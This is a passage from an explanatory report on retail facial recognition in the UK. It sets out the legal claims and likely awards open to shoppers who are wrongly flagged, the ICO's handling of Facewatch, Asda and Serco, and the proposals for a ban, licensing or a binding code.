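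The regulator can tell a company to correct its records or change its practices, but it cannot award compensation. If the regulator fails to deal with a complaint or report on progress within three months, the shopper can use section 166 of the DPA 2018 to ask a tribunal to order it to act. The tribunal cannot replace the regulator's conclusion with its own. In *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the regulator need not decide in every case whether the law was broken. A complaint is still worth making because it is free and may produce documents that help in court.

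### Which claims fit

The shopper does not have to complain before suing. Several claims may arise from one confrontation, each with its own time limit.

| Claim | What the shopper must prove | Time limit in England and Wales | Time limit in Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | A breach that caused financial loss, distress or other damage | Six years | Five years |
| Misuse of private information | An unjustified and sufficiently serious use of information that they could expect to stay private | Six years | Uncertain, as is the claim itself |
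| Defamation | An accusation to someone else that seriously harmed their reputation | One year | One year |
| False imprisonment (wrongful detention in Scotland) | Complete loss of freedom to leave, even briefly | Six years | Five years |
| Assault or battery (both "assault" in Scotland) | A threat of immediate force, or unwanted touching | Six years, or three for personal injury | Five years, or three for personal injury |
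| Discrimination | Worse treatment linked to a protected characteristic | Six months, unless the court allows longer | Six months, unless the court allows longer |

The data protection claim suits most cases. Article 82 of the UK GDPR provides compensation for "material or non-material damage", and section 168 of the DPA 2018 confirms that this includes distress. Section 169 gives a similar right for breaches of data protection law outside the UK GDPR, which a shopper would need mainly when also suing the police under Part 3.

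Article 82 also helps when the companies blame each other. If two controllers are involved in the same processing and both are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. A shopper could therefore sue both the shop and Facewatch over a false report that the shop wrote and Facewatch approved, and leave them to divide the compensation between them.

A claim for misuse of private information adds little to a case about a shopper being ejected by mistake. It is more useful if the shop has shared its suspicion widely, for example by posting the shopper's picture in a messaging group.

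A shopper whom a guard calls a thief in front of a queue may have a claim for defamation. The shopper does not have to prove financial loss, because theft is punishable by imprisonment. But the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and customers who do not know the shopper may forget the incident. The claim is stronger if the listeners know the shopper, as neighbours in a village shop would. Scotland has the same requirement under a 2021 Act, but Northern Ireland does not.

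The law also protects honest warnings between people with a legitimate interest in sharing them, so someone who alerts another shop's guards would often have a defence, unless they acted with malice. That exception could matter. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports a former security guard's claim that shops using Facewatch had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons".

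### If staff detain or search someone

Keeping a customer in a back office can be false imprisonment, though ordering one to leave is not. In England and Wales, section 24A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a guard to arrest someone for a past theft only if the theft happened. The guard also needs reasonable grounds to suspect that person and a good reason not to wait for the police. In *R v Self* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that the people who tried to detain a man for stealing a bar of chocolate had no power to do so, because a court had acquitted him of the theft.

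If staff had detained Long over the theft that never took place, they would have had no defence under section 24A. If a system wrongly matched a shopper to a real thief, the defence would depend on whether the guard had reasonable grounds for suspicion, and an unchecked alert would be weak evidence of that. Scots common law is stricter. To detain someone, a private person generally needs to have seen the crime or have equally certain evidence of it, so an alert about an old theft should not be enough.

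Guards have no general power to search customers. Touching someone to search them without consent is battery, and taking a bag by force can be a separate wrong. But a guard who has asked a customer to leave and given them time to go may use reasonable force to remove them. If a contractor employs the guard, the shopper may need to sue the contractor as well as the shop.

Under the Equality Act 2010, if the shopper proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, such as a guard passing over white customers who looked more like the suspect, the shop has to prove that it did not discriminate. The time limit for a discrimination claim is short, so a shopper who waits for the regulator's decision may be too late to bring one.

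### Proving damage

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd tried to sue Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing it had allegedly tracked without their consent. He wanted the same sum for each, without proof of how the tracking had affected any of them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, each person had to prove financial loss or distress, and losing control of their data was not enough.

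*Lloyd* makes it very difficult for one customer to sue on behalf of everyone a supermarket has scanned. Most shoppers never noticed the scan, and those it upset would each have to explain how it affected them. People whom staff wrongly ejected could still bring their claims together, but each would need their own evidence. Scotland has had a group procedure since 2020, though it covers only people who opt in.

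The Court of Appeal's decision in *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025) is more helpful to individuals. A pension administrator had posted the benefit statements of more than 750 current and former Sussex Police officers to old addresses. The statements gave dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. The High Court struck out all but 14 of the claims because the other 432 claimants could not show that anyone had opened their envelopes.

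The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It held that sending a statement to the wrong address could breach the GDPR even if nobody read it, and that claimants did not have to show that the resulting harm met a minimum level of seriousness. But any fear of misuse had to be objectively well-founded when the claimant felt it. Lord Justice Warby thought most people would not open a stranger's letter marked "Private and Confidential", so many of the officers might still lose. He left open whether fleeting annoyance counts as damage.

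A shopper whom staff threw out in front of others can prove damage more easily than the officers could, because the humiliation has already happened. The shopper's fear of another confrontation could also be well-founded while a false entry remains on a shared watchlist. If staff rejected a false match at once and the shopper learned of it from an access request, the shopper would struggle to prove any damage.

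The pension administrator, Equiniti, has appealed. Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages* reports that it argued at the Supreme Court hearing on 7 and 8 October 2026 that trivial breaches should not lead to compensation. The UK Supreme Court's page *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* listed no judgment in late November. If the justices restore a threshold, a public accusation of theft should usually meet it, but a shopper who was mildly upset for a few days could get no compensation.

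### What a claim might be worth

Awards for distress vary widely. No reported case closely matches a mistaken ejection from a shop, but several involve false allegations or intrusive cameras:

| Case | What happened | Award |
|---|---|---|
| *Driver v Crown Prosecution Service* (2022) | Prosecutors told a member of the public that they had received a file on a politician under investigation, causing him very modest distress | £250 |
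| *Halliday v Creation Consumer Finance* (2013) | A lender recorded a false debt with a credit agency | £750 for distress |
| *Woolley v Akram* (2017), Edinburgh Sheriff Court | A neighbour's cameras and microphones covered a couple's home for a long period | £8,634 each |
| *Clift v Slough Borough Council* (2010) | A council put a woman on a register of violent people and circulated her name too widely | £12,000 for libel |
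| *Aven v Orbis* (2020) | An intelligence company recorded false claims that two businessmen had delivered illicit cash | £18,000 each |

*Clift* is the case closest to a shop watchlist, but an uncertain guide to a claim against a shop. The council lost its defence for honest warnings partly because, as a public authority, it had to respect Article 8. *Aven* was also unusual because the allegations concerned corruption at the highest level of Russian politics.

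Going by these figures, a shopper could expect hundreds of pounds for a short confrontation with a prompt apology, and several thousand if a false accusation spread to many shops or led to a lasting illness. For false imprisonment, the Court of Appeal's 1997 guidance on claims against the police started at £500 for the first hour, roughly £1,000 or more at today's prices. Discrimination awards can be higher. The lowest band for injured feelings, set for employment tribunals but also used by other courts, ran from £1,200 to £12,100 in April 2025.

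Legal costs can easily exceed these sums. In England and Wales, a simple claim for up to £10,000 normally goes to the small claims track, where the winner recovers little of what they spend on lawyers. The equivalent Scottish procedure covers claims of up to £5,000. Defamation claims in England and Wales usually have to start in the High Court, which makes them a poor choice for most shoppers. A court can also strike out a claim if the likely benefit does not justify the proceedings, although the judges in *Farley* refused to dismiss the officers' claims as a group for that reason.

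### Claims so far

Most known outcomes have been apologies and small gestures. SmarterArticles reports that Sainsbury's offered Rajah a £75 voucher and that B&M offered Long a £25 voucher, which he refused. Anyone offered a voucher should check whether accepting it settles their claim.

In May 2024, Big Brother Watch announced that Sara, a shopper, was taking legal action against Facewatch and Home Bargains. Facewatch has admitted that it misidentified her, which would make a breach easier to prove. She said she had felt anxious and humiliated. No judgment or settlement appears to be public.

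A 62-year-old woman made a legal complaint against the same two companies in June 2025, after Home Bargains staff falsely accused her of stealing paracetamol worth 39p, according to Big Brother Watch's *Woman files legal complaint after facial recognition wrongly blacklisted her* (2025). Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone”* reports her daughter as saying that her mother had become afraid to shop alone and had needed counselling. Records of that counselling would be better evidence of damage than a general statement that she was upset. The outcome of her complaint is not public either.

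In April 2026, Big Brother Watch announced that the Metropolitan Police had paid Shaun Thompson an undisclosed sum over the stop near London Bridge, the only settlement announced so far. Officers had held him for more than 20 minutes, so the payment is a poor guide to what a shop would owe a customer it had only told to leave.

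## How the regulator has enforced the law against shops

The ICO does not appear to have fined or reprimanded any UK retailer over facial recognition, or ordered one to stop using it. It investigated Facewatch, the largest supplier, and told the company in 2022 that it had broken data protection law in several ways. It closed the case a year later without formal action. In 2024 it was stricter with an employer that scanned the faces of its staff.

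### Powers to investigate and punish

The UK GDPR and the DPA 2018 give the regulator six main powers over a retailer or its supplier. The Information Commission now holds these powers, but all the cases in this section date from when the ICO held them.

| Power | What the regulator can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Demand information or documents | The company can appeal, but deliberately giving a false answer is a crime |
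| Assessment notice | Carry out a compulsory audit, which can include entering premises and watching the system at work | Most audits take place by agreement, without a notice |
| Interview notice, which the 2025 Act added | Require current or former managers and staff to answer questions | Only if the regulator suspects a breach or an offence |
| Reprimand | Put a breach on the formal record | Does not stop the processing or cost the company anything |
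| Enforcement notice | Order a company to change its practice, stop using data or delete them | The company can appeal, and need not normally comply until the appeal ends |
| Penalty notice | Impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The fine must be proportionate, and the company can appeal |

The maximum fine in the table applies to the most serious breaches, such as scanning faces without a legal ground. Sainsbury's has annual sales of more than £30 billion, so its theoretical maximum for these breaches is above £1.2 billion. The maximum for failing to carry out a DPIA is lower, at £8.7 million or 2% of turnover.

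The ICO has used some of these powers in facial recognition cases that did not involve shops. In July 2024 it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for letting pupils pay for lunch with a face scan before the school had completed a DPIA. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. The American company had built a searchable database from billions of online photographs. Clearview was still contesting the case more than four years later. It argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

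### Six cases closed after the scanning stopped

The ICO completed its first six investigations into live facial recognition outside policing before it published its 2021 opinion. Every organisation had stopped using the technology, and those that had collected biometric data assured the ICO that they had deleted it. The ICO then gave advice and took no further action. Some of the cases involved plans that never went live, and some of the scanning took place under the Data Protection Act 1998, when the maximum fine was £500,000.

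An order to stop would have achieved little in those cases. A fine for past scanning might have deterred other companies, but the ICO chose to warn them through the opinion instead. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner at the time, wrote that she was "deeply concerned" about the technology's potential for misuse (Denham (2021), in *Information Commissioner’s Opinion addresses privacy concerns*). She promised to continue investigating its use in retail and to carry out a "proactive audit" of systems already in use.

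### What the ICO told Facewatch

Facewatch kept its system running throughout the ICO's investigation. The investigation took four years, according to *Dean Armstrong KC Advises Facewatch in Successful Personal Data Compliance*, an account by Maitland Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the company. ICO staff visited sites, interviewed people and found the company cooperative.

On 9 February 2022 the ICO sent Facewatch its assessment, based on the company's own documents. It concluded that Facewatch had failed to balance its interests and those of its client shops against the rights of the people it scanned. The ICO (2023) repeated the list of breaches in its closure letter:

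- lawfulness, fairness and transparency, under Article 5(1)(a) of the UK GDPR;
- purpose limitation, which restricts new uses of data, under Article 5(1)(b);
- storage limitation, which restricts how long a company keeps data, under Article 5(1)(e);
- the need for a legal ground, under Article 6;
- the rules on special category data, under Article 9;
- the rules on criminal offence data, under Article 10;
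- the rights of children, under Recital 38;
- the condition for unlawful acts, in paragraph 10 of Schedule 1 to the DPA 2018.

The findings on Articles 6 and 9 were the most serious because they cast doubt on whether Facewatch could scan anyone at all. Recital 38 helps courts interpret the UK GDPR but imposes no duty of its own, so the ICO's criticism was in effect that Facewatch had given too little weight to children when applying the other rules.

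The ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate interest and that the law allowed companies to use biometric data for that purpose. It did not conclude that face matching in shops was unlawful in itself. The breaches came from how Facewatch ran its service, so the company could try to correct them. The ICO did not list a breach of the accuracy principle, so its findings offer little help to shoppers such as Byron Long, who complains about a false report.

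The ICO set out these conclusions in a letter, not a formal notice, and no tribunal tested them. Facewatch sent it further information in March 2022 and again in November, after another request.

### The Southern Co-op complaint

Big Brother Watch made its complaint against Facewatch and Southern Co-op in July 2022. The chain was using the system in 35 of its 200 shops, according to ITPro's *Southern co-operative faces legal complaint for facial recognition CCTV*. The law firm AWO, which drafted the complaint, had found that staff could report incidents up to two years old. The incident categories included "verbal abuse", "urban explorer" and "other", according to SmarterArticles. None of these necessarily involves an unlawful act, so a shop that used them might have struggled to meet paragraph 10.

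The ICO had sent Facewatch its findings five months before Big Brother Watch complained, so the dates do not support Big Brother Watch's (2023) later description of the investigation as a response to its complaint. The complaint may have prompted the ICO's request for more information in September 2022, but the closure letter does not mention it. Big Brother Watch has a better case for its claim that the breaches vindicated the complaint, since both it and the ICO objected to how Facewatch was processing shoppers' data.

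On 30 March 2023 the ICO told AWO that it would take no further regulatory action. It does not appear to have published a separate decision on Southern Co-op. The chain had its own duties as a controller, including deciding whether each store needed the cameras, and the ICO could not establish whether the chain had met them by investigating its supplier.

### Changes the public can and cannot see

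In its closure letter of 28 March 2023, the ICO welcomed steps that Facewatch had taken or was going to take, so some of the improvements had only been promised when the case ended. The steps are redacted in the published copy. Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash* reports 12 redacted points and several more redactions in the ICO's further recommendations.

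Other sources describe some of the changes. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, disclosed three in a blog post on 31 March (Bonner (2023)). An ICO official described more to the *New York Times*, and Biometric Update repeated them. Facewatch's chief executive had announced another in 2022, according to SmarterArticles. The last column below is an inference, because the ICO has not published which change addressed which breach.

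| Change | Who disclosed it | Breach it may address |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on repeat offenders and significant offences | Bonner | Lawfulness and paragraph 10 |
| Keep people classed as vulnerable off the watchlist | Bonner | Children's rights |
| Appoint a data protection officer | Bonner | None directly |
| Put up more signs | ICO official | Transparency |
| Share information about fewer offenders and send fewer alerts | ICO official | Lawfulness and fairness |
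| Keep repeat offenders' images for one year after the last offence, down from two | Facewatch's chief executive | Storage limitation |

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Facewatch has kept to these changes. The company had cameras in nearly 400 shops in 2023 and now works with retailers that run thousands of shops, so total alerts could rise even if each shop received fewer. In 2022 the chief executive said Facewatch held images of ordinary shoppers for five days. The company's undated notice allows up to seven, which suggests the period has since grown.

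In 2023 someone used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the ICO's guidance, assessments and letters to Facewatch. The ICO released a redacted copy of the letter closing the case but withheld the rest. In its reply of 9 June, the ICO (2023) acknowledged a public interest in knowing why it had closed the case, but feared that disclosure would hamper future discussions with Facewatch and make other companies less open with investigators.

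The ICO has less choice about disclosing information that came from Facewatch itself. Section 132 of the DPA 2018 bars its staff from disclosing what a business has told them in confidence unless they have lawful authority. Facewatch could provide that authority by consenting to the publication of the list of changes. The ICO asked for Facewatch's views in 2023 and took account of its expectation that the material would stay private. The ICO (2024) again cited section 132 when it re-sent the redacted letter in October 2024.

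### Whether Facewatch was "fully compliant"

Facewatch presented the closure as a victory. It announced on its website and social media that the "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch" and that the regulator had found it fully compliant with data protection law. It also put the slogan on a trade show banner with the ICO's logo. Police Professional's *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO* repeated the claim, describing it as the result of a formal assessment.

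Bonner had written that he was satisfied Facewatch had "a legitimate purpose" for using people's information, given the improvements it had made and was still making. He also warned that the decision did not "give a green light to the blanket use of this technology". The ICO had decided not to act, but it had not certified the system.

On 22 May 2023 the ICO said publicly that it "had not provided blanket approval of the company". It asked Facewatch to revise its statement and remove the logo, and Facewatch changed the wording on its website. That day the ICO also added a paragraph to Bonner's post, saying that the decision applied only to the specific points he had discussed and to Facewatch "at a point in time".

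A retailer that signs up today therefore cannot use the 2023 decision in place of its own assessment. The decision also cannot cover later products such as Facewatch Live, the platform for sending case files to the police, which went into live testing on 23 October 2026, according to SmarterArticles.

The closure letter left the ICO free to return to the case if it received new information or reports of further incidents. Several shoppers have since said publicly that they were wrongly accused, and Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about Byron Long's treatment. No new decision on Facewatch appears to be public.

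### Asda's trial

In 2025 Asda tested live facial recognition from the company FaiceTech in five Greater Manchester supermarkets. Big Brother Watch asked the ICO to halt the trial (*Asda faces legal complaint after “unlawful” facial recognition trial*, 2025). The group objected that staff could mark a shopper as a "person of interest" without telling them, and that Asda shared these profiles between stores, along with allegations of unwanted conduct. It also argued that the scanning was for private benefit, which would count against Asda under paragraph 10.

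Quinn reports in *Asda Faces ICO Complaint After “Unlawful” Facial Recognition Trial* that Asda replied that it was using the technology only for a limited period. A short trial is easier to justify than a permanent system, but in its 2021 opinion the ICO considered that data protection law applies to any live scanning, even if the operator calls it a trial.

The ICO has not published an outcome. Its disclosure log entry *IC-379813-M7T6* (2025) shows that on 16 May 2025, five days before Big Brother Watch announced the complaint, the ICO held no information that answered a request about Asda's use of the technology. Asda had to notify the regulator only if its DPIA left a high risk that Asda could not reduce.

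The ICO gave a similar answer in February 2026 to someone who asked whether it was tracking the use of facial recognition cameras (ICO's *IC-471489-C4N9* (2026)). These replies suggest that the regulator had no register of the shops using the technology and relied largely on complaints, news reports and what companies chose to tell it. However, the replies cover only recorded information, so officials may have known more.

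### Why Serco Leisure had to stop

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres for community trusts, used facial recognition from May 2017 to record when staff arrived and left. Two sites also used fingerprints. In February 2024 the ICO (2024) served nine enforcement notices on Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven trusts, covering 38 sites. The notices gave the organisations three months to stop the scanning and destroy any biometric data that the law did not require them to keep. This was the ICO's first enforcement action against an employer, according to HR Magazine's *ICO bans leisure centres from using biometric data to monitor employees*.

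Serco had a DPIA and a legitimate interests assessment, and argued that some employees had abused sign-in sheets and ID cards. The law firm DLA Piper explains that this was not enough because Serco had not shown that the abuse was widespread or that disciplining the people responsible would have failed. Serco also relied on an Article 9 condition for employment law without identifying a legal duty that required biometric data, and it lacked an appropriate policy document. It did not tell staff about alternatives, even when an employee complained.

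According to The Independent's *Serco Leisure ordered to stop using facial recognition tech on workers*, Serco said in its defence that it had taken external legal advice and that the ICO had known about the system for years. It still promised to comply fully with the notice.

The ICO found that Serco had breached Articles 5(1)(a), 6 and 9. It had found that Facewatch breached these and other provisions, and Facewatch's cameras scanned far more people than Serco's 2,283 employees, so neither the number of breaches nor the number of people scanned explains why only Serco received an order. It mattered more that Serco could have recorded attendance with ID cards or fobs, without biometric data, so no change to its face scanning would have made the scanning necessary. A fob cannot identify a banned thief at a shop door, and the ICO thought that Facewatch could make its system lawful by changing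 it.

Serco's staff were also in a weaker position than most shoppers, who can usually go elsewhere. Their employer had presented the scan as a condition of getting paid, and they might have feared the consequences of objecting. The reasoning about evidence still applies to shops, so a retailer that has not tried other measures, or has no policy document, would have much the same problem as Serco.

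### Audits of police forces, but not of shops

The ICO has examined police use of facial recognition much more systematically than shops' use. On 20 August 2025 it announced the results of a joint audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police (ICO (2025)). 5 Essex Chambers' *Public or Private Eye?* (2025) describes the results as broadly positive. The forces had people check matches, carried out thorough DPIAs and quickly deleted data when there was no match, but they needed better records and training. By March 2026 the ICO had also published summaries for Essex and Leicestershire and was auditing West Yorkshire Police, and an audit of Greater Manchester Police was due in April.

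The ICO reported on the programme as a whole in August 2026. It made 107 recommendations to five police forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Compliance was inconsistent, and forces needed clearer senior oversight, better records of where images came from, and checks on accuracy and bias.

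Through its audits, the ICO also revealed that Essex Police had paused live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that a study had found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. No comparable study of a system in UK shops appears to be public.

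The ICO does not appear to have audited any retailer or supplier over facial recognition, despite Denham's promise in 2021. The facial recognition work in the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) covers only the police. ICO staff visited Facewatch's sites, but as part of an investigation, and the ICO published no audit report. It may have carried out an audit without publishing it, though the summaries of its police audits suggest that it would want to publicise one.

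The ICO's police audits also ended in recommendations, so it has not been harsher on the police than on shops. But it inspected several forces without waiting for a scandal and published enough detail for others to learn from the results. Sainsbury's and its customers have no equivalent account of the Facewatch system.

### Advice or punishment?

Bonner defended closing the Facewatch investigation by arguing that innovative ways of preventing crime benefit society and that the company had responded to the ICO's concerns. Changing the supplier's practice could also improve the system in every client shop at once. The ICO's defence of confidentiality also supports this approach, because investigators learn more when companies speak openly. An order might have achieved less in the short term, since Facewatch could have appealed and kept its cameras running during the appeal. The Clearview case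 shows how long such a dispute can last.

Big Brother Watch called it "deeply disappointing" that serious breaches had led only to advice. It maintained that Facewatch's system was still unlawful and pointed to the Mercadona fine, but Spain had no equivalent of paragraph 10. Deterrence is a stronger argument for punishment, because a retailer that looks at the Facewatch case could reasonably conclude that it can start scanning and correct any breaches if the regulator asks.

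Advice was not especially quick either. The investigation took four years, including more than a year after the ICO had identified the breaches. Serco, by comparison, received its final notice about three months after a preliminary one. The ICO could also have reprimanded Facewatch without making it switch off any cameras. A reprimand would have put the breaches on the public record in 2023 and made the "fully compliant" claim much harder to sustain.

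The ICO's approach might still have worked if it had checked the promised changes and published what it found. The reported watchlist entries for £1 thefts and the false report about Long are good reasons to inspect Facewatch's system, though they do not prove that the company broke its promises. The Information Commission could inspect the system now by serving an assessment notice, without waiting for another complaint or a change in the law.

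## What critics say is missing, and the code proposed for businesses

Some critics of facial recognition in shops want Parliament to ban it, some would let a shop use it only with a regulator's permission, and others want binding rules. On 4 November 2026 the government promised a legal code for businesses that use the technology against crime, but did not say in its announcement who would enforce the code or when it would take effect.

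### Ban, licence or code

In its *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), Big Brother Watch asks Parliament to ban anyone outside law enforcement from using mass facial recognition in places open to the public, whatever the purpose. Liberty (2022) also called for a ban. In October 2023, 65 parliamentarians and 32 rights and race equality groups demanded an immediate stop to live facial recognition for public surveillance, according to Big Brother Watch's *Private sector use of live facial recognition* (2026).

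PROBabLE Futures, a university research project on AI in criminal justice, favours something closer to a licence. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) propose making it an offence for organisations, including supermarkets, to use facial recognition and similar technology for law enforcement, public safety or crime prevention unless they meet conditions set out in a new Act. The idea comes from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which takes this approach to some kinds of surveillance by public agencies.

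The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, supports the same structure. His office oversees how the police keep DNA and fingerprints, and encourages compliance with the government's code on surveillance cameras. Several passages in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026) match the PROBabLE Futures submission almost word for word, so the two responses are better read as one argument than as two independent ones.

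The Ryder Review of 2022, which the barrister Matthew Ryder led for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommended suspending public use of live facial recognition until a legally binding code was in place. Ryder thought private companies urgently needed a code too. The institute's 2025 report, *An Eye on the Future*, called for legislation with stricter duties for riskier uses and an independent regulator to enforce them. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, also prefers layers of rules to a ban, with general principles and key safeguards in an Act and the details in secondary legislation.

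### No Act that mentions facial recognition

Big Brother Watch complains that no Act of Parliament contains the words "facial recognition", whereas fingerprinting and DNA testing have specific legislation. In January 2024, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee asked for a legislative framework for police use of live facial recognition. Later that year, after an inquiry into shoplifting, it recommended regulations and best practice guidance for private companies.

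The regulator has replied that the technology "does not operate in a legal vacuum". In a statement on 13 August 2025, the ICO (2025) pointed out that data protection law already requires any use of biometric data to be lawful, fair and proportionate. Most of the statement was about the police, but this requirement applies equally to shops.

Big Brother Watch partly agrees, because it says the UK GDPR already prohibits retailers from scanning faces without consent to prevent low-level crime. If that is right, the main problem is weak enforcement. A new statute would still help by settling whether paragraph 10 of Schedule 1 to the DPA 2018 permits the scanning, a question campaigners and the regulator have disputed for years.

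The group also wants UK law to be at least as strict as the EU's AI Act. Copying that Act would change little for shops because its restrictions on live facial recognition apply to law enforcement. The EU relied on the GDPR to regulate private users because national regulators had already used it to prohibit some systems. Big Brother Watch's proposed ban on private use would therefore go further than the AI Act.

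### No approval before the cameras go on

A retailer currently decides for itself whether its system is lawful, and usually need not consult the regulator first. Oswald and colleagues would replace this with requirements that depend on the risk:

- **Low risk**, such as CCTV that switches on when it detects a person: the user follows a code of practice and makes an entry in a public register.
- **Medium risk**, such as retrospective facial recognition: the user must also notify the regulator and register the results of a scientific evaluation.
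- **High risk**, such as live facial recognition: the regulator must accept the underlying science, certify the product and authorise the particular use.

Under this scheme, Tesco could search stored images in 3,000 stores after notifying the regulator and registering its evaluation, but Sainsbury's would need permission for its live cameras.

Webster also wants prior approval for high-risk uses, but would have the regulator assess types of technology rather than individual systems. This would be quicker, though it would test only part of a shop's case for using the technology. The regulator could find that live face matching works reliably without checking whether a particular branch has a serious crime problem or has tried hiring an extra guard.

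The main objection to prior approval is the cost. Interviewees told the PROBabLE Futures team that a rigorous evaluation could take up to 30% of a police project's budget. An independent convenience store could not afford one. Certifying a supplier's product could spread the cost across all the supplier's clients, and the researchers suggest that the regulator could also authorise whole classes of use. But if the regulator gave a chain one authorisation for 200 supermarkets, it would again not be checking whether each store needed the cameras.

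### No public list of systems

The regulator's public register of businesses that pay the data protection fee does not show which of them use facial recognition, so nobody outside the industry can look up which shops scan faces. The PROBabLE Futures scheme would require even low-risk users to appear in a transparency register.

Computer Weekly reported in 2021 that the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group (BFEG), which advises the Home Office, wanted a public record of live facial recognition projects that the police ran with private companies. The group's study covered shops and shopping centres and included evidence from Southern Co-op.

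Two secret projects show why a register might be useful. According to Big Brother Watch, the company that maintains Granary Square, near King's Cross station in London, had an agreement to share photographs with the Metropolitan Police for two years. In 2018 Greater Manchester Police ran live facial recognition at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, for six months. In both cases the police supplied pictures of people they were looking for.

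Retailers can reply that they must already by law tell customers about facial recognition, and that chains such as Sainsbury's have announced their rollouts. But signs at the door do not help a regulator choose which systems to inspect, or a researcher compare crime in shops with and without them. A register would be unlikely to help thieves avoid the cameras, since shops that comply with the law already display the same information at their entrances.

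### A camera code that shops can ignore

Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, the Home Secretary issues a Surveillance Camera Code of Practice for England and Wales. The police and local authorities must have regard to its 12 guiding principles, but shops do not have to.

The code has also covered facial recognition only briefly. The government revised it after *Bridges*, and the draft required users of live systems to justify them, follow an authorisation process, delete unused biometric data quickly and consider the effects on protected groups. Tony Porter, a former Surveillance Camera Commissioner, thought the draft gave the police and the public little guidance, according to Biometric Update's *New UK live facial recognition code proposed has potential for adverse effects*. Computer Weekly counted six mentions of live facial recognition in the 20-page draft. Liberty urged Parliament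 to reject the revised code because it considered the code an insufficient legal framework, but the code came into force in January 2022.

Some businesses have followed the code voluntarily. Biometric Update's *Facewatch gets UK Code of Practice certification for live retail facial recognition* reports that Facewatch obtained a certificate of compliance, valid until March 2024, from the commissioner's office after an assessment by an industry inspection body. The ICO had found breaches in 2022, and Facewatch had made changes since then, so the certificate was not necessarily wrong. But a customer who saw it could easily have assumed the system had always been lawful.

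Webster wants the government to keep the code, revise it and transfer it from the Home Secretary to a new regulator. He does not think voluntary self-regulation is enough to ensure compliance. He and the PROBabLE Futures researchers also argue that requiring private companies only to have regard to new rules, as the police must with the present code, would be too weak.

### Two sets of rules on one street

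In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page argued that the government should not confine its reforms to law enforcement. He gave the example of someone who walks past a police facial recognition van and then into a Sainsbury's. Two systems scan the person's face within minutes, but the remedies for misidentification depend on which system made the mistake. On the blog Inforrm, Page argued that a shopper's legal protection should not depend on who operates the camera.

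Webster warns of a "perverse two-tier system" in which the police face tight rules while businesses install unreliable or disproportionate systems and then expect the police to use the results. Very few public surveillance systems belong to the police, who rely heavily on footage from councils, shops and doorbells. Strict rules on police cameras would therefore not cover much of the material officers use. Facewatch's plan to alert the police within seconds would increase this reliance. Civil liberties groups called the plan a "dangerous escalation", according to Stan (2026) in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*.

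Some differences between the rules for police and shops make sense, because police can arrest people and search national databases and so need limits that shops do not. But this does not justify letting shops put people on watchlists on weaker evidence, or test their software less thoroughly, when the scan itself is much the same.

### Private lists without an appeal

Shops can accuse someone of a crime and have other stores exclude them without an investigation or any set standard of proof. Big Brother Watch calls this "unaccountable private policing" and says the people accused have no recourse.

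People whom a company has accused and listed can ask for their data, have errors corrected, complain to the regulator and sue, but they lack a quick and independent decision on whether the accusation is true. The company that listed them handles the first complaint, the regulator need not rule on every case, and a court claim may cost more than it recovers.

People can appeal against being put on some other private blacklists. If a bank reports a customer to Cifas, a shared fraud database, the customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell the bank to remove the entry and pay compensation. There is no equivalent appeal process for retailers' watchlists.

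The reform proposals deal more with how people are added to watchlists than with how they are removed. Oswald and colleagues want a statutory code to set the standard of proof or suspicion for listing a suspected shoplifter. Webster wants rules on how users create watchlists and delete images, with inspectors checking compliance. Both measures could prevent some false entries, but neither would let someone outside the company decide a case like that of Byron Long, whom B&M falsely accused of theft.

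### What retailers say

Retailers mostly defend facial recognition on safety grounds. Sainsbury's says it is expanding its use of the technology in response to shoplifting and abuse of staff, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). The British Retail Consortium's figures on violence and abuse support the argument that staff cannot wait years for Parliament to act. The consortium does not appear to have taken a public position on the proposed code.

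Safety is a good argument against a ban, at least for shops with serious violence. It is a weaker argument against a register or a standard of evidence for watchlists, because a shop could still recognise a man who had attacked its cashier under either rule. Its strength against prior approval is somewhere in between, because staff would remain at risk while the shop waited for a decision. The PROBabLE Futures team would allow emergency use in cases of high harm, which could reduce that risk.

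Paul Gerrard of the Co-op Group, which is separate from Southern Co-op, told the Lords committee in September 2024 that the group had no plans to use live facial recognition. He could not see what helpful intervention it would lead to, and worried that staff who confronted people after an alert would face more violence. Customers have objected too. Asda received more than 5,000 complaint emails about its 2025 trial, and campaigners have urged shoppers to boycott Sainsbury's, SC Media reported. Neither company is legally required to respond.

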